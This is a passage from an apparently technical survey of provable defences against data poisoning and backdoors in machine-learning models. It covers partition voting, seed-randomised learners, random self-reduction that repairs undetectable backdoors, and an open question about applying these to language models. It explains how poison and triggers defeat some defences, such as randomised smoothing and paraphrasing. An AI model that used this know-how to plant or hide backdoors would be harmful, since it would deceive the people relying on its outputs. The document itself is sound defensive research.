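For example, let n be a million and ε be 0.0001, so that the adversary controls 100 rows. The learner splits the data into 700 parts of about 1,430 rows each and trains a model on each part. The vote is wrong only if at least 350 models are wrong. The adversary controls at most 100 models, so at least 250 of the others must be wrong too. If d = 10, a good learner trained on 1,430 clean rows errs on at most about 10/1,430, or 0.7%, of inputs. At least 250 clean models can therefore be wrong together on at most 0.7% ÷ (250/700), or about 2%, of inputs.

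The matching lower bound shows that every nontrivial class has some distribution on which every learner has an error of this order. For large neural networks, d can easily exceed 1/ε, in which case the formula gives no guarantee. The error is also an average over inputs from the honest distribution, so a failure rate of 2% gives no protection against a password that this distribution almost never produces. The owner can still compute a certificate for that input from the votes on it.

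### Randomness and a public seed

Randomness matters when the labels are noisy, so that even the best function in the class makes mistakes. Suppose the learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and has to predict one more, whose result the adversary already knows. Without an attack, any learner would be wrong half the time. But if the learner predicts whichever side came up more often, an adversary who can change 1.5% of the tosses can nearly always make it wrong, because the number of heads is within 150 of 5,000 in 99.7% of cases. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a similar attack exists against every deterministic learner and can make it err at least about twice as often as the best function.

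They left open whether a random learner could avoid this. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can. In the coin example, the learner picks 67 of the 10,000 tosses at random and follows their majority. On average, the adversary changed only one of the 67, and one toss seldom decides the majority, so the error rises from 50% to about 60% instead of nearly 100%. In general, the lowest achievable error exceeds the best function's error by about √(dε), up to logarithmic factors. The learner that achieves this picks a function at random, favouring those that make fewer errors on the data.

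One would expect the protection to disappear if the adversary knows the seed, since a random learner with a known seed is deterministic. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the owner can avoid this by using the randomness differently. Let q(S, x) be the probability that the original learner, trained on S, answers yes on input x. The new learner takes a single random number u between 0 and 1 from the seed, and

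answers yes if u ≤ q(S, x).

In the coin example, the poison can lower q from 0.5 to about 0.4 or raise it to about 0.6. If the correct answer is yes, an adversary that knows u can force a "no" only if u is above 0.4, which happens 60% of the time, no more often than if it didn't know the seed.

For any fixed u, this learner is still fragile for a coin whose bias puts q close to u. The guarantee holds because the coin's bias does not depend on the seed. If the adversary could read the seed and then steer the owner towards a different source of honest data, the proof would no longer apply.

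The rule with u uses the same number for every dataset, so a change to the data can affect the answer only if it changes q. Ordinary training doesn't use its seed this way, and in the greetings example each new pattern gave the adversary another coin toss. The drawback of the rule is that estimating q for a neural network may take many training runs.

### Removing a backdoor that nobody can detect

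*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for getting correct answers from a finished model that is accurate on average but may contain any kind of backdoor. The method does not test whether the model has one.

Vafa (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a lecture at MIT, uses a faulty calculator to explain random self-reduction, a technique that replaces one question with random questions whose answers determine the answer to the original. Suppose the calculator gets a few sums wrong, possibly including 595 + 1431. Instead of entering that sum, the user picks a random number r and enters (595 + r) + (1431 − r). With r = 200, this is 795 + 1231 = 2026. The user repeats this with other values of r and takes the most common result. Whoever rigged the calculator to fail on 595 + 1431 gains nothing, because the user doesn't enter that sum.

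The same works for a model of a linear function. Let the true function be f(x) = 3x + 5, where only the remainder after division by 101 counts, and suppose the adversary has rigged the model to answer 0 at x = 7 instead of 26. The owner picks a random step b, say 10, and asks the model about 17 and 27. It answers 56 and 86. Since f is linear,

f(7) = 2 · f(17) − f(27) = 112 − 86 = 26.

Each of the two queries is uniformly random, so if the model is wrong on at most one input in six, both answers are right at least two thirds of the time. If the owner repeats the process enough times with new random queries, the most common result is almost certainly correct. For a polynomial of degree d in many variables, the owner queries the model at d + 1 points on a random line through the input.

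When inputs are real numbers confined to a bounded region, a step along the line may leave that region. Goldwasser and colleagues found a way to pick points on a line through the input so that each is uniformly distributed over the region. Their method magnifies errors, because almost all the volume of an n-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. Two random points on a line from the centre are therefore close together and far from the centre, so extrapolating from them to the centre makes a small error at each about n times larger. In 1,000 dimensions, the model's error must be at most 1/20,000 on most inputs for the final answer's error to be at most 1 on every input. For polynomials of degree d, errors can grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d.

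Another method produces an entire clean model. It works for functions on bit strings that are close to a weighted sum of parities in which every nonzero weight has size at least τ. Small decision trees are examples. The owner queries the suspect model to find which parities have large weights, then re-estimates those weights from clean data.

The adversary can't influence the list of parities, because every sufficiently accurate model gives the same list, with or without a backdoor. For τ = 0.3, the method requires the model's mean squared error to be at most 0.0025, so no weight can be off by more than 0.1. Parities that belong in the sum then have weights of at least 0.2 in the suspect model, and all others have weights of at most 0.1.

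A backdoor doesn't have to be detectable for this to work, because the owner treats backdoored and clean models the same way. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues give a simpler example, in which overwriting the last few entries of every input with random values disables the signature backdoor. But the owner has to know which entries the model can do without.

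Randomised smoothing, a common defence that averages the model's answers over small random changes to an input, is less reliable than random self-reduction. An adversary can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of the input it cares about without noticeably reducing the model's average accuracy. Random self-reduction is less exposed to this attack because it queries the model at points from all over the region.

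Random self-reduction needs structure in the true function. If the function were as irregular as a random table, its values at other inputs wouldn't help determine its value at the input in question. The pseudorandom functions of Christiano and colleagues look like such a table, so random self-reduction can't repair their backdoored circuits.

### Assumptions compared

In this table, d is the VC dimension.

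| Guarantee | Poison | True function | Clean data | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting by parts (Levine and Feizi) | At most about half the winning margin, in rows | Any, if each part has enough rows to learn it | None | Each input separately |
| Optimal learning, clean labels (Hanneke and colleagues) | Share well below 1/d | In a class of dimension d | None | Average over honest inputs |
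| Optimal learning, noisy labels (Chornomaz and colleagues) | Share well below 1/d | Approximately in a class of dimension d | None, but the honest distribution must not depend on the seed | Average over honest inputs |
| Oblivious defence (Goldwasser and colleagues) | No limit, if the model stays accurate on average | Nearly linear, polynomial or a sum of large parities | A sample to check accuracy; more for some versions | Every input in the region |

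The oblivious defence tolerates the most poison, but its proofs assume that honest inputs are spread uniformly over the whole region, so they don't cover the two-number spam filter. The poisoned filter is perfectly accurate on clean emails, but that doesn't show that it is correct at the points on a line through a triggered email, so the method would reproduce the backdoor.

In the poisoning game, the owner also has no certified clean sample. For the accuracy check, the owner can instead use rows of S that were kept out of training, since a share ε of poison among them changes the measured error rate by at most ε. The weights in the parity-based method are less safe, because poison could shift each of them by up to 2ε.

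Voting is the only one of these methods that researchers have applied to language models. Vafa lists as an open question whether natural language has any useful form of random self-reduction. Paraphrasing a prompt would not be enough, because a trigger that depends on meaning could survive in every paraphrase. Paraphrases keep the prompt's meaning and so stay close to it, as in randomised smoothing.
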